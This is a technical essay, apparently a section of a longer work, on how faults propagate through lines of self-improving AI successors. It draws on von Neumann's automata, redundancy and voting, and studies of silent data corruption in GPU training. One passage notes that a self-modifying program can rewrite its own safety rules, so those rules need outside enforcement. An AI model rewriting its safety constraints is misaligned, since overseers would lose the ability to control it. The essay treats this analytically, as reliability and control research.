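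John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton shows which errors a successor inherits. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes it as having a constructor that builds a machine from a blueprint and a copier that duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it. A controller runs the copier, then the constructor, and attaches the copy to the new machine. A part that wears out in the parent after the child is complete does not affect the child, but if a symbol in the blueprint changes, the copier reproduces the change and all later machines inherit it. A more accurate copier would not prevent this, because the copier is already duplicating the changed blueprint accurately.

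Zhang and colleagues note that damage to the core of such a machine leaves it sterile, while a change to an added module can pass to its descendants. Similarly, in a tiling agent, an error that stops the checker from accepting any proof ends the line, and the default outcome ∅ covers this case. An error in the stored goal might leave the agent able to write proofs and build successors, but for the wrong goal. Over many generations, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that do not stop the machine from reproducing.

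Designers can make some inherited errors repairable, for example by keeping the original goal, axioms and checker in read-only memory and having each generation compare its own copies with them. Comparison with one reference copy shows that something has changed, and a majority vote among three copies can also show which one is wrong. This works only for parts that are supposed to stay the same. The successor's new code has no original to compare it with, so the parent has to rely on a proof or a test. A test is less reliable than comparison with an original because its scores can mislead, as in the chain of updates that Moser and colleagues construct.

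### Redundancy and its floor

Redundancy can reduce q itself. If three machines carry out each delegation separately and a voter accepts the majority result, the majority is wrong only when at least two machines fail. When each machine has an independent fault probability of q = 0.001, the chance of this is 3q²(1 − q) + q³, or about 0.000003. This figure holds only if the voter is perfect. If the voter fails once in a thousand delegations, the three machines are no better than one.

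The three machines may also share something, such as a power supply or a design flaw. Let a shared cause ruin all three with probability 0.0001. The fault probability is then about 0.000103, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. The effect on the register example is large:

| Arrangement | Fault probability per delegation | Delegations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 0.001 | 9 |
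| Three machines, independent faults | about 0.000003 | about 3,300 |
| Three machines with a shared cause | about 0.000103 | 95 |
| Any number of machines with the same shared cause | at least 0.0001 | at most 98 |

Adding machines beyond three is almost pointless in this case. Separate power supplies or chips from different manufacturers would be a better use of the money. The program is also a shared cause of failure. Voting corrects a machine that departs from its program, but if the program is wrong, all three machines will give the same wrong answer.

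### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In a 1956 paper, von Neumann dealt with circuits in which every part can fail, including the voters. Suppose that each of a voter's three inputs is wrong with independent probability η, and that the voter itself gives the opposite of the correct vote with probability ε. (Here ε is von Neumann's error rate for a component, not the tolerance of a tiling proof.) The output is then wrong with probability:

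η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Suppose each voter fails with probability ε = 0.001 and the signals start out wrong 5% of the time. The error rate is 0.82% after one layer of voters and 0.12% after two, and then stays close to 0.1% however many layers the circuit has. It never falls below ε, since the last voter can always fail. With voters of this kind, ε has to be below one sixth. Above that, the error rate drifts towards 50% and the signal is lost.

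Von Neumann made circuits more reliable by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. A bundle counts as 1 if a large majority of its wires are 1, and layers of voters keep restoring that majority. The chance that a bundle has the wrong value falls roughly exponentially with the number of wires.

This makes an endless line of successors look more feasible. Suppose, as an invented example, that every 100 extra wires make a bundle ten times less likely to fail. Going from a thousand steps to a billion at the same overall risk then takes only 600 more wires per bundle. If each generation adds about 30 wires per bundle, the fault probability halves each time, which is the schedule that let the register job continue without end.

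The mathematician Péter Gács later showed that a computation can repair itself continually even if every part is exposed to errors. His machine is an endless row of simple cells, each of which updates its state from its neighbours' states and sometimes makes a mistake. Groups of cells act as one larger, more reliable cell, groups of those form a still larger one, and so on. If the error rate is low enough, the row can store information and compute forever. A finite row will eventually lose what it stores, though this may take an extremely long time.

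Both results assume limits on how faults occur. Von Neumann assumes that each part fails independently of the other parts and of its own past failures. Gács allows some dependence, but the probability that k particular updates all go wrong must be at most ε^k. A permanently defective part violates this condition. If one cell in a thousand always errs, the chance that a given cell errs ten times in a row is one in a thousand, whereas the condition with ε = 0.001 allows at most 0.001¹⁰. Both results also cover only departures from the design. If the circuit's wiring or the cells' rule is wrong, the machine will reliably carry out the wrong computation.

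### What faults look like in the field

Engineers call it silent data corruption when a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Google engineers reported a few defective processor cores per several thousand machines. Meta published a study of its own machines the same year. About one machine in a thousand in Meta's fleet was affected, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). These figures count defective hardware, so they do not measure how often it produces errors. Meta (2025) attributes silent errors largely to defects in the silicon and describes a case in which a single wrong computation caused rows of data to go missing. Random bit flips, the older kind of fault, had by then fallen to about one per million devices.

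More recent evidence comes from the training of large language models, which runs on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection system that ran alongside production training at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours. After selected calculations, the system runs a check that takes little computation. It then uses idle moments to confirm anything suspicious, for instance by repeating the calculation and comparing the results bit by bit. It found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, and other methods found only one further incident. The system slowed training by 0.86%.

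That is one detected incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At this rate, a single GPU would run for about 220 years between incidents, while a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Meta's figures for training runs on 16,000 GPUs, in which hardware failed every 2.78 hours and silent corruption caused about 1.4% of the failures. That is also one silent corruption roughly every eight days.

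The incidents were far from independent. Lei and colleagues found that all of them were permanent faults that recurred on the same devices. If 18 incidents had struck 10,000 GPUs at random, the chance that any two would hit the same GPU is only about 1.5%, yet just 13 GPUs were faulty. An older study at the physics laboratory CERN, which *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* also summarises, points the same way. In 2007, a test on 3,000 computers found 500 errors on 100 of them. Errors scattered at random would have reached about 460. (These comparisons are calculations from the published counts.)

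A permanent fault may not cause an error every time. Lei and colleagues trained the same small model 50 times on one faulty GPU under identical settings, and only one run gave a different result. They traced the fault to matrix multiplication and repeated the operation about 920,000 times. When the correct value was about −8.58 × 10²⁰, the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. These errors occurred only for certain ranges of input.

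Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. They reran the work that had first revealed each fault and counted how often the GPU made an error. The rates ranged from every time to once in 100 million. Some of the defects arose after manufacture. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of them, another quarter appeared within two months, a tenth within six months, and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU began to fail, its error rate usually rose. Both studies come from ByteDance, so the pattern may partly reflect that company's chips and workloads.

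The defective GPUs showed no unusual temperatures or clock speeds, and the hardware's count of memory errors did not help identify them. This weakens the suggestion that A1 fit A0 with monitors for temperature and memory errors. Standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Monitoring can also make a defective GPU seem more reliable than it is. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed monitoring to the program, the error rates of two defective GPUs fell, probably because the monitoring changed the timing of the calculations.

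Examples with one flipped bit are also too mild. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a GPU for over three million simulator hours, and single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip patterns. A safeguard that handles only one wrong bit may miss most of a defective chip's errors. The doubled green and blue computations avoid this weakness because they allow for any wrong number.

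Engineers reduce fault rates as they get to know a chip. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), which describes Meta's adoption of AMD GPUs, reports that the rate of training failures has more than halved from its peak after work on several new problems, including silent corruption. But the rate is converging on that of Meta's NVIDIA GPUs, and an endless line of successors needs rates that keep falling towards zero.

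### Why a field rate is not a value of q

These rates can't be used directly as q, first because the units differ. The ByteDance rate is per GPU-hour, while q in the register example is per delegation. If every incident spoiled the successor, a delegation could use about 1,900 GPU-hours before its fault probability reached 0.001. Training a successor on 10,000 GPUs would reach that total in under 12 minutes.

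Most incidents probably matter less than this. By definition, q includes only faults that change what the successor does, and many errors have little effect on a trained model. When Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%, the effect on the model's loss (its measured error) was at first below 5% and then became harder to see. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), which deliberately injected faults, found that some bit positions and stages of training are more sensitive than others. A formal proof checker lacks this tolerance, because if it mistakes one formula for another, no later step averages the mistake away.

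Safeguards also change the figure. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* reports that limiting the range of values during training reduces the harm from silent corruption. This limit does not prevent corruption from producing invalid numbers, and it may make training worse on healthy hardware.

A fault rate measured in the field can also be too low, because it leaves out undetected faults. Small errors are the most likely to go undetected. One of the 23 defective GPUs produced errors of less than 0.001, which later calculations could easily mask. Whether an error that small matters to a successor depends on where it occurs, which a count of incidents does not show.

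The most serious problem is that a fleet average combines many good machines with a few bad ones. Suppose that one machine in a thousand is defective and spoils every delegation, while the others never fail. The average fault probability is 0.001. If each successor moves to a new machine chosen at random, the register agent can approve nine delegations, as before. If the whole line stays on one machine, the chance of failure is 0.001 however long the line is, so the agent can approve any number. The same fleet and the same average thus give a limit of nine or no limit at all. (This example and its conclusions are not from the field studies.)

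Redundancy calls for the opposite approach, because three copies on one defective machine may all be wrong together, which probably won't happen on separate machines. An agent with this fleet might therefore choose three machines, compare them constantly, and keep them as long as they agree. The ByteDance data suggest a limit to this plan, because GPUs age. A machine that has worked well for nine generations may be about to fail, and comparison can easily miss a defect that appears once in 100 million runs until the machine does fail.

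In real AI training, the closest thing to an inherited error is corruption in a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which training can resume. Zheng and colleagues found that training may continue after a silent error and save further corrupted checkpoints. Engineers can repair this by going back to a checkpoint from before the fault, but they first have to know when the fault occurred. They can't date it reliably from the loss, because errors inside the model appeared well before the loss showed any difference. Similarly, an agent that keeps its ancestors' programs can undo an inherited error only if it can tell which ancestor was the last one without the error.

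### Trust over a limited horizon

A parent can also keep the total risk under control by trusting its successor only for a limited time. Zhang and colleagues propose something similar for self-improving programs. In their model, a program recovers its own source code, simulates it for at most T steps, evaluates the result, and writes a modified program that becomes the next generation. To avoid the Löbian obstacle, they give up exact self-verification and require only "approximate successor trust" over the horizon T.

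They do not define this kind of trust. The model defines T precisely, as the maximum length of the simulation, but they do not say how large an error "approximate" allows or how errors combine over successive generations. Their formal results concern which programs self-modification can reach and whether an evaluator can recognise improvements, so none of them bounds these errors.

The model used by Zhang and colleagues also leaves out hardware faults. One of its axioms states that running the core of the program recovers the full source code exactly. A theorem about the structure that self-modifying programs must have covers only changes that the program computes itself, and excludes "blind physical perturbation" of the code. Zhang and colleagues note that self-referential programs are very fragile under random disturbances, but they do not estimate the effect. They also prove that such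 a program can in principle rewrite any safety rule in its own code, and conclude that firm rules need enforcement from outside, for instance by hardware. Rules enforced that way would be no more reliable than the hardware.

The definition and calculations in this paragraph are not in the paper. One could say that a parent trusts its successor to within ε over T steps if the chance of a harmful departure from the simulated behaviour in those steps is at most ε. Over n generations that each run for T steps, the chance of any harmful departure is then at most nε, whether or not the departures are independent. To keep this bound at or below 1% for a thousand generations, ε must be at most one in 100,000. For a billion generations, it must be at most one in 100 billion, the same figure as for Fallenstein's emulation. Limiting each estimate to T steps makes it easier to obtain but does not loosen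 the limit on the total.

A simulation on the parent's chip gives no evidence about the successor's chip if the successor will use a different one. If both use the same chip, the simulation might reveal a fault that occurs every time, but the chip would also have to evaluate the result correctly. A single simulation will usually miss faults like those at ByteDance, which appear in one run out of 50 or one in millions.

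Zhang and colleagues' procedure for replacing a program's core has a useful place to add a check for errors. The program first stores the new core as inactive data, then hands control to it, and finally overwrites the old one. The parent could delay the overwriting until several other machines had run the new core and produced matching results. If the results differed, control could return to the old core, and the error would not reach the next generation.
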